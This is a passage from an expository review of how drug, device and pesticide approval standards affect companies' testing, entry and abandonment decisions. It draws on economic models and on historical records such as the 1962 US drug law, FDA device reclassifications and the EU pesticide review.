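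The concession is also smaller than it looks. At the start, the company needed results that multiplied the odds that its product was good by 8.5. Once the posterior is 0.10 and the standard has been reduced to 0.60, it needs results that multiply those odds by 13.5. A product with a bad record therefore needs more favourable evidence from that point than a new product does. The regulator's alternative to a standard of 0.60 is no further testing, since a standard of 0.74 would have ended the project.

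None of this helps a regulator that must limit the share of bad products it approves, because that share rises from 6% to 11% in the illustration. The change is worthwhile only if the regulator is allowed to weigh the 57 extra good products against the 34 extra bad ones.

The regulator also has to know when the company would quit, which depends on the cost of testing and the value of approval. If approval were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the company would keep testing at a posterior of 0.14 without any encouragement, and the regulator would be accepting weaker evidence unnecessarily. Companies with valuable products would therefore have a reason to claim that they couldn't afford more testing. Like the separate standards for each applicant in the one-shot model, the rule works best when the regulator knows the company's finances.

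### A fast track for confident applicants

So far, the company has known no more about its product than the regulator. McClellan then assumes that the company has some private information, which makes it either confident or doubtful. As with Shi and colleagues' menu of tests, the regulator wants to ask less of confident companies without tempting doubtful ones to pretend to be confident.

McClellan proposes two tracks. A company that reports doubt about its product gets the falling standard described above. A company that reports confidence may get a fast track, with a low initial standard and a failure point. If the evidence falls to the failure point, the regulator does not reject the product, but it takes the company off the fast track and immediately raises the standard just enough that a doubtful company in the same position would quit. The regulator then gradually lowers the standard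 as the evidence reaches new lows, and later adjusts it only to keep the confident company testing.

The threat works because the two companies expect different results from the same tests. For example, suppose the fast track approves a product once the results have multiplied the odds that it is good by four, and removes it once they have halved those odds. A good product is approved four times in seven, and a bad one once in seven. A company that is 90% sure its product is good then has a 47% chance of removal, compared with 75% for a company that is 25% sure.

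Removal also hurts doubtful companies more, because one that exaggerated its confidence has nothing left to gain, while a confident company can still gain by meeting the higher standard. The regulator can move the failure point closer to the starting point until a false claim is worth no more to a doubtful company than the honest track. Rejecting the product at the failure point would deter false claims equally well, but it would also end the testing of products whose makers were honestly confident.

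This scheme works only if the regulator can commit to applying the higher standard to companies it removes from the fast track. Once only confident companies choose that track, the regulator knows that any company it removes was honest but unlucky. Applying the higher standard then hurts both sides, so the regulator will be tempted to waive it. If companies expect this, less confident ones will also apply for the fast track. McClellan's rule for companies without private information could work without such a commitment.

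McClellan compares his fast track with the FDA's expedited programmes, although the FDA selects drugs for those because they treat serious diseases with few treatments, not because their makers are especially confident.

Private information also makes it possible for higher testing costs to help McClellan's regulator, because a doubtful company is less willing than a confident one to pay for a long series of tests. Without private information, higher costs always hurt the regulator because they make companies quicker to quit. McClellan sees this possible benefit as a reason to have companies rather than the government pay for trials.

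### Learning after approval

Approval is final under all the rules so far, but regulators can also withdraw products later, and patients can sue. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) ask how approval, withdrawal and liability should work together in *Regulation with Experimentation*.

In the model, the company first tests the product at its own expense. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, possibly at a different rate, until the probability that the product is good, given the evidence, falls low enough for withdrawal. A good product does good and a bad one does harm for as long as it is on sale. The company earns the same from either, so without regulation it would release the product untested and never withdraw it.

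A mistaken approval does less harm if the regulator can later withdraw the product. In the earlier illustration, the public gains 300 from a good product and loses 300 from a bad one, so the break-even belief is 0.5. If monitoring removed bad products after half of this harm, the loss would be 150 and the break-even belief would fall to 0.33. If it removed them after a tenth of the harm, the break-even belief would be 0.09. These figures leave out good products that the regulator withdraws by mistake. A lower entry standard is then reasonable even if nobody is worried about companies giving up.

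Incentives can justify relaxing standards further. A good product may be worth far more to society than to its maker, as with a vaccine that also protects people who never buy it. Henry and colleagues call this difference the positive externality. When it is large, the company gives up testing too early, and the regulator should encourage it to continue by making both approval and withdrawal standards more lenient than would otherwise be ideal. The company instead tests for too long if the externality is small, because it ignores the harm that a bad product would do.

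Liability reduces excessive testing because a company that must pay for harm expects less profit from a doubtful product and gives up sooner. If the externality is small, the regulator can set the approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and use liability to end unpromising projects. If the externality is large, liability makes things worse, and Henry and colleagues conclude that approval should protect the company from lawsuits. They apply this to COVID-19 vaccines, for which several governments promised to indemnify the manufacturers.

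A withdrawal order and liability can remove a product at the same posterior belief but affect testing differently. Under liability, the company pays for the time a bad product spent on the market, while under a withdrawal order it keeps what it earned. The company therefore expects more profit under a withdrawal order and tests for longer before giving up.

Henry and colleagues say that approval regulation should be lenient whenever it is used. Lenient here means below the standard a planner would choose if it ran the tests itself and counted every benefit and harm to society, so a lenient standard may still be strict. The conclusion depends on liability being available. Without it, the regulator should respond to a small externality with stricter standards, to discourage companies from testing for too long.

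### Harm that withdrawal cannot undo

The argument for a lower entry standard depends on harm building up gradually and stopping when the product leaves the market. If a bad product does all its harm at once, withdrawing it prevents none of that harm, and the break-even belief in the illustration returns to 0.5. If the immediate harm were ten times as large, it would be 0.91. Slow or unreliable monitoring also raises the break-even belief, because more of the harm happens before anyone acts.

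Henry and colleagues briefly consider products that cause occasional accidents instead of steady harm. They note that if the company makes a fixed payment after an accident, liability gives it no reason to withdraw the product, since the harm is already done. The regulator has to order the withdrawal, which can prevent a second accident but not the first.

Henry and colleagues use aircraft as one example of lenient approval combined with liability. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify many parts of their own aircraft, and a 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions. Boeing's 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days, and the US government grounded it only after fatal crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Henry and colleagues say their model can explain this pattern. The case also shows the limits of learning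 after release, because the information came from the crashes.

The case for leniency is doubtful for many drugs too. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that reports of side effects are incomplete and that conclusions drawn from ordinary medical records are notoriously unreliable. Hilzenrath found that many FDA-ordered studies of marketed products were late, which also weakens the case. A regulator that lowers its entry standard because it expects to learn more later should know who will produce that evidence and what happens if it doesn't arrive.

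### Paying part of the cost of testing

A regulator that can pay for testing has less need to relax its standard. Henry and colleagues note that unlimited subsidies could produce the ideal amount of testing in their model, but they doubt this is practical, because someone has to provide the money and companies must be willing to reveal what their inventions cost and are worth.

In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study a subsidy that covers a fraction of a company's total testing cost only if its product is approved. The company does not know whether the product works. It runs a series of trials, chooses the size of each, and can quit after any of them.

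The regulator judges the results with an e-value, a score for the strength of the evidence. The score is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the product is no better than the baseline. The regulator multiplies the scores from successive trials and approves the product if the combined score reaches 20. A product no better than the baseline has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, however many trials the company runs and whenever it decides to stop. An ordinary p-value limit of 0.05 doesn't give this protection, because a company that kept adding patients and checking the results would have many chances to pass by luck.

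Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated the development of an antibiotic that works in 65% of patients, compared with a baseline of 50%. Approval is worth $240 million to the company and $2 billion to society. The company can run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each, and each trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient. Four trials of 200 patients would cost about $248 million, more than approval is worth to the company.

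The best subsidy for society was 10.8% of the testing cost. It reduced the company's chance of quitting by about 22% and raised the benefit to society by about 5.5%. The subsidy has the most effect late in a long programme, because the payment grows with the amount already spent. A company that has run three full trials needs a 26% chance of approval to justify a fourth. With the subsidy, it would also receive about $27 million towards its costs if it won approval, so a 23% chance is enough.

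The company's best plan stays the same within each of 49 ranges of subsidy, so raising the subsidy inside a range costs the public money without changing the plan. The best subsidy is therefore always at the bottom of a range, where it is just large enough to change the company's plan.

Most of the benefit in the simulation came from testing in stages. The staged, subsidised programme raised the benefit to society by 50% to 60% compared with a single unsubsidised trial of up to 800 patients, and by more than 35% compared with a single trial given its best subsidy. Letting companies review results before deciding whether to continue may therefore keep more of them testing than a modest payment would.

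The simulation has some features that make these gains uncertain. It counts every approval as a benefit to society, with no deduction for harm from a bad product, and relies on the 5% limit to keep false approvals rare. The regulator is assumed to know how much the company would earn. The particular e-value also matters. By its formula, a drug must work in more than about 62% of patients for its score to grow steadily. A drug that works in 60% is better than the baseline, but its score tends to fall as the trial gets larger, so a subsidy would do little for it. (Artola Velasco and colleagues say that their method can use other e-values.)

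In the simulation, the regulator knows how confident the company is at the start, which avoids the problem that McClellan raises. In the general method, the regulator only has an estimate of that confidence and offers every company the same subsidy, which makes it cheaper for companies with little confidence to continue in the hope of approval. Paying the subsidy only on approval limits this risk, because a company whose product fails still bears the full cost.

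### Milestone payments

Regulators can also give rewards in stages. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts of Bates and colleagues, which make it unprofitable to submit a product known to be bad. In the new version, the company pays an entry cost and gathers evidence for as long as it likes, and the regulator gives a fixed reward the first time the evidence reaches each milestone. The reward could be money or permission to sell in part of the market.

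A company with a bad product could stop after a lucky run and keep what it has earned. Chugg and colleagues prevent this with a budget for rewards. They measure evidence with a running score like the one in the antibiotic example. A bad product's score has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching *a*, so a reward of *r* at that level earns the company at most *r*/*a* on average. If the *r*/*a* amounts for all the rewards add up to no more than the entry cost, a company with a bad product can't expect a profit, whatever it does.

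Suppose the entry cost is $10 million and there are two milestones, at scores of 4 and 20. The budget requires that

r₁/4 + r₂/20 ≤ $10 million.

The regulator could offer $20 million at the first milestone and $100 million at the second. A bad product reaches the first milestone at most 25% of the time and the second at most 5% of the time, so its maker expects at most $5 million from each. That is at most $10 million in total, just enough to repay the entry cost. If a good product reached them 90% and 80% of the time, its maker would expect $18 million plus $80 million, for a profit of $88 million after the entry cost.

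Early rewards use up the budget quickly. If the regulator raised the first reward to $30 million, it would have to cut the second to $50 million, and the most a company could earn would fall from $120 million to $80 million. If it offered only one reward, at a score of 20, that reward could be $200 million. Early milestones suit companies that are short of money or impatient, while later ones let the regulator offer larger rewards for strong evidence.

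Chugg and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for every stopping plan, so the regulator doesn't need to know how the company makes decisions. The regulator also doesn't need to know how many products are bad. The guarantee covers average profits, so some makers of bad products will still profit by chance. A company that doesn't know its product is bad may also enter, as in the other models where deterrence depends on what applicants already know.

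In the basic contract, the company pays nothing after the entry cost, so it has no reason to quit when rewards arrive in stages. We therefore cannot tell from the model whether milestones would prevent abandonment in a trial that costs money every month. Such costs would make the contract even less attractive to makers of bad products. Suppose moving from the first milestone to the second in the example above cost another $30 million. A company with a bad product that had just reached a score of 4 would have at most a 20% chance of reaching 20. It would expect at most $20 million from continuing, so it would stop. The maker of the good product would have an 89% chance and would continue.

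The budget does not ensure that good products are worth testing, either. A product only slightly better than the baseline accumulates evidence slowly, so a company that needs its money soon may not recover the entry cost. The staged contract also assumes that the regulator never takes a reward back. If the reward is permission to sell in part of the market, the product stays on sale there even if later results are bad. This rules out the withdrawals that Henry and colleagues rely on to justify early release.

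## Drug and device records before and after standards changed

Studies of real approvals can estimate how many fewer products are approved when a standard rises, but few show whether companies never tested the missing products, abandoned them or had them rejected. A new rule also tends to change several things at once, including the strength of the evidence required, the time needed to collect it, companies' uncertainty about what the regulator wants and their exposure to lawsuits.

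### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, an American drug company had to submit proof that its drug was safe but not that it worked. According to the National Academies, it could start selling the drug 60 days later unless the FDA found it unsafe. Senate hearings that began in 1959 examined claims that companies were charging high prices for drugs of doubtful value. Then thalidomide caused limb defects in thousands of European children, and in 1962 Congress changed the law. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective, removed the time limit on the FDA's decision, and allowed the agency to stop or change human trials.

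The best-known estimate of the law's effect comes from *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973). Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single substance that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To separate the law's effect from that of other changes, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. His model assumes that the number of drugs companies want on the market rises with prescriptions and spending on doctors. In the model, companies close about two thirds of the gap between that number and the number they have each year. He fitted the model to the years from 1948 to 1962 and applied it to the years after the law. It predicted 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced, and he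 concluded that the law explained the whole decline.

The model fits the earlier years well, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law. But it relies on only 15 annual observations and includes only influences on demand. If drugs became harder to discover after 1962, the resulting drop in new drugs would appear in the model as an effect of the law.

### Other explanations for the decline

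The FDA at first denied that any valuable drugs were missing. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found this hard to verify because experts disagreed about which drugs were important. Most academic lists showed a decline, as did at least one earlier FDA ranking. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales also fell. Those introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20% of sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 accounted for 5.5%.

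To check whether the law had mainly removed ineffective drugs, Peltzman looked at the judgments of hospitals, state expert panels and the American Medical Association. According to Grabowski and colleagues, these judgments suggest that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If so, removing every ineffective drug would explain only about 4 of the 25 missing each year. But the experts often had to judge the older drugs without the kind of trial the new law required, so they may have missed some that didn't work.

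Schmidt also argued that the easy discoveries had been made in the 1950s, leaving fewer opportunities. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and that the number of new drugs would have fallen "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A third explanation was that testing had become more expensive because of better methods of detecting toxic effects, which companies would have adopted anyway to avoid lawsuits.

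In 1972 Martin Baily tried to separate the law's effect from a shortage of opportunities by relating new drugs to research spending. His equation implies that the law multiplied the cost of developing a given number of drugs by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the measure of lost opportunities no longer had a clear effect, and the estimated multiple for the law rose to almost 10. Because the estimate changed so much, it is not a reliable guide to the size of the law's effect.

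Britain is a better comparison because thalidomide had affected it directly, and it introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. According to figures that Peltzman cites, the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 in 1966–71, a fall of 54%. Peltzman's model also indicates a large decline, with an estimated shortfall of 66% in 1966–71.

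The British comparison has errors in both directions. Many drugs sold in Britain came from American companies, so the American law probably reduced the British count too, which would make the 54% too low. But companies also began to launch more of their American discoveries in Britain first, which raised the British count and exaggerated the gap. To limit these problems, Grabowski and colleagues compared the number of drugs discovered in each country with research spending there. British companies were also discovering fewer drugs while spending more on research, so Peltzman was probably wrong to attribute all of the American decline to the law.

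### Did companies stop starting, or stop finishing?

Peltzman's count cannot show at which stage the missing drugs disappeared, but failure rates during human testing give some idea. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in three drugs entering human tests in the 1950s reached the market. A later survey of 15 large companies, which did 80% of American drug research, found that only 7.1% of the drugs they planned to test in people between 1963 and 1967 had won approval by April 1974.

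If companies had put the same number of drugs into human tests in both periods, this change alone would have cut new drugs by more than three quarters. The decline was about 61%. Many drugs therefore seem to have been abandoned or rejected after testing began, as Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts when a higher standard raises the abandonment point. But the two estimates come from different sources, some of the later drugs may have won approval after 1974, and neither figure separates drugs that companies abandoned from those the FDA turned down.

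Testing effort is harder to measure. Peltzman estimated that companies spent an average of $13.4 million on research for each new drug (or its equivalent in lesser products) from 1963 to 1969, and would have spent $6.9 million if the law had not changed. They may have tested each drug more thoroughly, but spending per successful drug also rises when more projects fail, because it includes the money spent on failures.

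Companies also moved towards larger markets, as the one-shot models predict when proof becomes more expensive. The average drug category that received an important new drug accounted for 1.8% of all prescriptions before the law and 3.5% afterwards.

### When proof takes a long time

A standard can also deter testing by requiring evidence that takes years to collect, even if that evidence is no stronger. A cancer trial that measures survival has to continue until enough patients have died. Patients with late-stage cancer die sooner, so their trials are shorter, as Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* explains. Trials of treatments for early-stage cancer, or of drugs to prevent cancer, take much longer.

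The delay matters because patents expire. Suppose a drug would earn $100 million a year and has 15 years of patent protection left when its trial begins. If the trial takes 3 years, the company can sell the drug under patent for 12 years and earn $1.2 billion. If it takes 12 years, the company earns only $300 million, even if the trial costs the same and the drug is just as likely to succeed.

Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, compared research investment across cancer treatments with trials of different lengths. They found that companies favour projects that finish quickly, and they suggest that the fixed patent term and a preference for early profits explain this. They measure which projects companies invest in, so the study is mainly about entry. Its main weakness is that early and late cancers differ in more than trial length. Late-stage disease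 may be easier to study, or patients and insurers may pay more to treat it, and either could attract research regardless of how long trials take.

One remedy is to use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival, such as whether a tumour has shrunk, which could shorten a trial by years. But a surrogate helps only if it predicts outcomes that matter to patients, and rosiglitazone raised doubts about relying on blood sugar in diabetes trials. The other two remedies, research subsidies and changes to patents, would make long trials more profitable without weakening the evidence.

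### Going first and getting help

Uncertainty about what the regulator wants can also cause delay. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first high-risk medical device of each kind with later ones. The first spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in FDA review, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones.

Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) reports that she instead attributes delays to a lack of familiarity with the approval procedure. Once one company has been through it, later applicants know better which evidence to supply. This gives each company a reason to wait for another to go first, even if all of them would be willing to meet the standard.

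Stern estimates that the delay accounts for more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. A cost of that size would deter only companies already close to breaking even. Small companies may be more vulnerable because they have less money to last through a long review. Her study measures review time directly but provides less evidence about entry, because devices whose makers gave up before applying have no review time. The effect could also differ in other industries, since earlier studies of drugs found that going first brought a regulatory advantage.

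The FDA's breakthrough designation addresses this kind of uncertainty for drugs. Since 2012 the agency has been able to give companies more advice and attention on a drug for a serious condition if early clinical results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The company still has to show that the drug is safe and effective. So if the designation keeps more drugs in development, it may be because companies waste less time on unsuitable trials rather than because the approval standard is lower.

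The designation's effect is hard to measure because the FDA gives it to drugs that have already done well in early tests. Such drugs would probably move through testing faster and fail less often than others even without extra help. A fair comparison would need drugs with equally good early results that did not receive the designation. It would also have to include drugs that companies abandoned, since a study of approved drugs alone cannot show whether the programme kept companies from giving up on others.

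*Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But the pandemic made every month of delay extraordinarily harmful, and governments had promised to buy vaccines before the trials finished, so the estimate is weak evidence about how fast the FDA should approve an ordinary drug.

### Devices that moved to a lighter class

The FDA has also relaxed its requirements for some products while leaving them in place for similar ones, which gives researchers a clearer comparison than the 1962 law. The agency sorts medical devices into three classes. For a low-risk Class I device, companies generally need only register. A moderate-risk Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and showing this costs an average of $24 million and takes ten months. A high-risk Class III device generally needs clinical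 evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average. (The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.)

A company with a 50% chance of approval would need a device worth at least $150 million to justify the Class III cost, but only $48 million for Class II. If many devices fall between those values, moving a type of device from Class III to Class II should bring in many new applicants.

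Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. A second group, including ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared the change in each type with the change over the same period in three sets of types that had not moved by then: similar types that never moved, types with related medical uses, and types that the FDA moved later. Before the moves, the affected devices followed much the same trends as the others, which makes it less likely that the FDA was responding to a boom already under way.

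| What changed | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Rose by at least 140% | Rose by 62%, but not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| Firms entering for the first time | Rose by 600% in device applications | Rose by 72% in patent filings |
| Prices of procedures using the device | Little change | Fell by 32% |
| Serious harm | No consistent change | Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% |

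The largest percentage increases start from very low numbers. Before the move to Class II, each device type attracted an average of 0.1 new firms a year, so a 600% increase means 0.6 more firms a year, or one extra firm about every 20 months. The increase in patents was larger in absolute terms. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, summarised an earlier version of the study, in which patent filings rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5.

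The timing of the response may reveal some of the products that regulators normally never see. Device applications jumped as soon as the new rules took effect, while patents rose gradually. New research takes years, so many of the first applications were probably for devices that companies had already developed. Rogers suggests that companies had held some back because approval was too expensive. Others may already have been on sale in Europe, or may have been existing devices that companies adapted for a new use.

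The response was also much larger among companies with little experience of FDA reviews. After the move to Class II, the least experienced quarter submitted about 850% more new devices, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced quarter. The least experienced companies started from a lower base, which makes their percentage look larger. The difference is consistent with Stern's finding that knowing the procedure matters, and with Carpenter and Ting's assumption that testing costs experienced firms less.

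These results are mainly about entry. They show that companies respond strongly when approval becomes easier, but not which part of the change they respond to, because a device that moves from Class III to Class II needs less evidence, costs less to approve and spends less time in review. Stern's 7% applies only to an additional delay, so it isn't directly comparable with Rogers's much larger percentages. A stricter rule also wouldn't necessarily have an equal effect in the opposite direction. Companies that have already built a factory and learned the procedure may stay when requirements rise, just as the company in the earlier example continued after paying for its first trial.

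The price result is less certain than it appears in the table. Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures, and the matches cover only 15 of the device types that moved to Class I. The estimated fall in prices was about 13% when human experts made the matches.

### Why lighter approval did not always mean more harm

In the models, an easier standard lets through more bad products. The move from Class III to Class II does not clearly contradict this. Rogers found no consistent change in serious harm, but the preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations, and Fiedler described the safety results in the earlier version as mixed and somewhat noisy. The study covers only 12 types of device, so it could easily miss a real increase in harm. It also counts reported incidents, which can rise just because more patients use a device.

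Reported hospitalisations fell sharply after device types moved from Class II to Class I, which conflicts with the models. Deaths seem to have fallen too, though they were already rare, at about 0.2 a year per device type. For the 15 types with data on use, the improvement remained after Rogers adjusted for the number of procedures.

Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. Companies that met the Class II requirements could often cite their compliance as a defence when injured patients sued them. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost that defence and had more reason to make the device safe. Most of the approval models leave out the possibility that a change in regulation leads companies to make safer products, because in these models a product is good or bad from the start and the only question is whether the evidence reveals which.

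Two comparisons support the explanation that devices became safer because their makers faced more liability. The first is between large companies and small ones, which have less to lose in court because they can go bankrupt instead of paying. After the move to Class I, the chance that a large company filed a patent mentioning safety more than doubled, while small companies responded less and their safety record improved less. The second involves another group of devices that the FDA moved to Class I in 2015. Their makers had no special legal protection before the move, so their liability did not change, and the data showed no improvement in safety. But this was a single episode, and there may have been too few data to detect an improvement.

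The result therefore shows that safety can improve when liability replaces approval requirements and companies can afford to pay damages, not that removing the requirements makes products safer in general. This fits Henry and colleagues' case for combining lenient approval with liability.

The age of the technology may also matter. Rogers found better safety results for older types of device, whose faults manufacturers and doctors already understood. The estimates suggest that a move from Class III to Class II stops increasing the share of serious incidents once a device type has been in use for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. These thresholds are rough. When Rogers used the number of serious incidents instead of their share, the link with age was weak for moves from Class III to Class II and could easily be due to chance for moves from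 Class II to Class I.

The conclusion is further limited because the FDA chose to move these devices in the belief that lighter rules would be enough to control their risks. More than 80% of Class III device types are over 30 years old, but many may still be in that class because they are dangerous. A regulator that moved all of them because of their age could get a much worse result.

### More products or better products

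None of these counts measures welfare, the overall benefit to patients and companies. Suppose a new rule removes 25 drugs a year, and each good drug would give patients 30 units of benefit while each bad one would do 10 units of harm. If 5 of the missing drugs are good and 20 are bad, patients gain 50 units a year. If 20 are good and 5 are bad, they lose 550. The count falls by 25 in both cases. Patents are no better, because a patent can be valuable to its owner for taking sales from a rival product that works equally well.

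Peltzman recognised this and tried to value the missing drugs. He reasoned that if many drugs sold before 1962 had been useless, doctors would have discovered this and prescribed them less. But important new drugs introduced in 1960–62 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories, 8.3%, one year and four years after launch. From small changes in prices and sales, he estimated that patients had wasted $0.4 million in the first year on a typical year's new drugs, compared with a benefit of $43 million. He concluded that the law cost patients between $330 million and $400 million for each year's drugs, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

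Peltzman's calculation is weakest in assuming that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and see apparently good results. This is why regulators ask for controlled trials. Sales may have stayed stable because doctors were right about the drugs, or merely because they did not change their minds. The calculation also leaves out any improvement in safety, and Peltzman warned readers to treat his figures only as rough orders of magnitude.

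Proof of effectiveness can also make the remaining products more valuable, because doctors who trust approved drugs more may prescribe a good one sooner and to more patients. Peltzman acknowledged that the law might have increased demand for new drugs in this way. He found little sign of it, since each important new drug accounted for about 0.1% of all prescriptions both before and after the law.

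Testing seems to be more valuable for high-risk devices. Manufacturers have usually launched these devices in Europe, where the rules required less evidence, well before the FDA approved them, and some never reached the United States. Europe would therefore come out ahead on a count of available devices. Grennan and Town (2020), whom Rogers cites in support of strict review for risky new devices, used the difference between the two systems to study coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. They estimated the effects on both market entry and testing, and concluded that American requirements were close to the level with the greatest total benefit and that Europe would have gained from more testing. Their result depends on a model of how doctors choose between stents and learn about their quality, and it may not apply to simpler devices.

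A rule can improve welfare while reducing the number of new products. *Peltzman Revisited* also examines generic drugs, which are copies that other companies sell after a patent expires. After a 2017 law made it easier to sell generics, more generics entered the market and prices fell. The study finds that this competition discourages companies from developing new drugs, because they expect to lose sales to generics, but that patients gain more from the lower prices than they lose from having fewer new drugs.

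## Products already on sale when regulators asked for new data

A regulator that asks for new evidence about products already on sale starts with a list of them, so it can count those whose owners supply nothing. Researchers can only estimate the equivalent number for new products. The owner of an existing product must pay for tests or give up the sales, much like a new applicant. But the owner already knows what the product earns, and may have learned from years of use how the tests would turn out.

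### Most European pesticides left without a verdict

In 1993, under Directive 91/414, the European Union began to review every active substance (the ingredient that kills the pest or weed) already on sale in at least one member state. The campaign group PAN Europe explains that each applicant had to prove its substance was safe for people and the environment. A substance without a dossier was therefore removed, even if no one suspected it of doing harm.

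The review ended in 2009. According to a European Commission text that EUbusiness republished, about 250 of some 1,000 substances passed and about 70 failed. The other 67%, roughly 670, dropped out because companies submitted no dossier, submitted an incomplete one or withdrew theirs. The Commission counts these three groups together, although companies that withdrew a dossier may have learned something from studies that other companies never began.

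Fruitnet's *Pesticide testing* reported that the EU health commissioner, Androulla Vassiliou, presented all the removals as a gain in safety and said "our food has become greener". Fewer than one in ten of the removed substances had failed an assessment.

### Too expensive to test, or likely to fail?

Suppose the new studies for an old pesticide cost €4 million. A substance with a 95% chance of passing and €3 million in future profit isn't worth testing, and neither is one with a 10% chance and €30 million. In the first case, a good product is probably lost. In the second, the owner uses private knowledge to drop a product that would probably have failed, which is the useful kind of deterrence in models of statistical thresholds. Both cases appear in the records only as missing dossiers.

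The European review may have lost anywhere from zero to about 520 substances that would have passed. Of the roughly 320 substances that received a verdict, 78% passed. If the 670 others were just as safe on average, about 520 of them would have passed too. If their owners all left because they correctly expected to fail, none would have.

Neither extreme is likely. The 70 failures suggest that owners couldn't predict the result perfectly, since a company certain of failure would have had little reason to complete a dossier. But a company that has sold a pesticide for twenty years has seen how it works in fields and how it affects the people who spray it, so it probably knows more about its product than a drug company knows about a new drug. The owners who stayed were presumably more confident than those who left, so 520 is probably too high.

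Losing a substance that would have passed may matter little if farmers had several alternatives. Manufacturers were most worried about niche markets, according to Pest Magazine's *Pesticide review programme completed under Directive 91/414/EEC* (2015). The EU allowed member states to keep some unapproved substances for "essential uses" on particular crops. These exemptions suggest some removed substances were hard to replace, but they don't show the substances were safe.

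### The American review

The United States had the same problem with old pesticides. Many were on sale based on testing methods that had become obsolete (Ferguson and Gray, *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, 1989). In October 1988 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up its review of these pesticides and allowed it to charge fees for the work (EPA press release, 1988). The fees added to the cost of keeping a product on the market.

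The review covered about 1,150 active ingredients, which the EPA sorted into 613 groups of related substances. The EPA completed its review of 384 groups, the last in September 2008, and the other 229, or 37%, ended in cancellation. The EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Facts* places these cancellations in the early years of the programme, so most of the owners who left had probably not seen bad results from new studies. They left because of what they already knew or because of what the studies would cost, and the timing fits both explanations.

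The American share of 37% is hard to compare with the European 67% because the EPA counted groups of ingredients, and a group could survive even if some of its members did not. The European count also included substances that companies sold in only one country, where sales may have been too small to pay for a dossier.

After deciding on an ingredient, the EPA reviewed the products that contained it. By March 2009 it had finished with 10,178 of 22,239 products, according to the EPA's *Product Reregistration*. More than half of these, 5,714, were cancelled, while 3,472 were re-registered and 979 had their registrations amended. Because the agency had already reviewed the ingredients, newly discovered dangers in them probably don't explain most of the cancellations. Many of the cancelled products may have been near-duplicates that their owners no longer wanted to pay for, in which case farmers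 lost little.

### Crops with small sales

A count of ingredients misses the crop uses that companies drop. Regulators want to know how much residue remains on each kind of food, so a company may keep a pesticide on the market but stop selling it for a particular crop.

For example, an insecticide might earn $5 million a year from maize and $60,000 a year from parsley. If the residue studies for each crop cost $500,000, the maize studies pay for themselves in about five weeks and the parsley studies in more than eight years. The company will keep the ingredient but stop selling it for parsley, even if it is sure that the parsley studies would succeed. A count of ingredients would still treat this as a success, because the ingredient remains on sale for maize.

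The owner's private knowledge is a poor explanation for such a withdrawal. If the owner thought the insecticide itself was dangerous, it would have reason to worry about maize too. The owner might still expect unusually high residues on one crop, but a general pattern of withdrawals from small crops would suggest that cost was the reason.

American policy treats these losses as a cost problem. IR-4, a publicly funded research programme, runs residue studies for crops that companies consider too small to justify the expense. A 1996 pesticide law also gave companies up to three more years of exclusive rights over their test data if they registered enough minor uses. Neither measure changes the safety standard.

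### Who counts the missing medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made a similar demand of manufacturers whose products range from sticking plasters to pacemakers. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) traces the law to several scandals. Poly Implant Prothèse had made breast implants from industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. Some metal hip joints and surgical meshes also had safety problems, and companies had collected too little clinical data on some devices. Requiring more clinical evidence is a sensible response to the problems with hips and meshes, but it would do little to stop a manufacturer from selling a different product from the one it tested.

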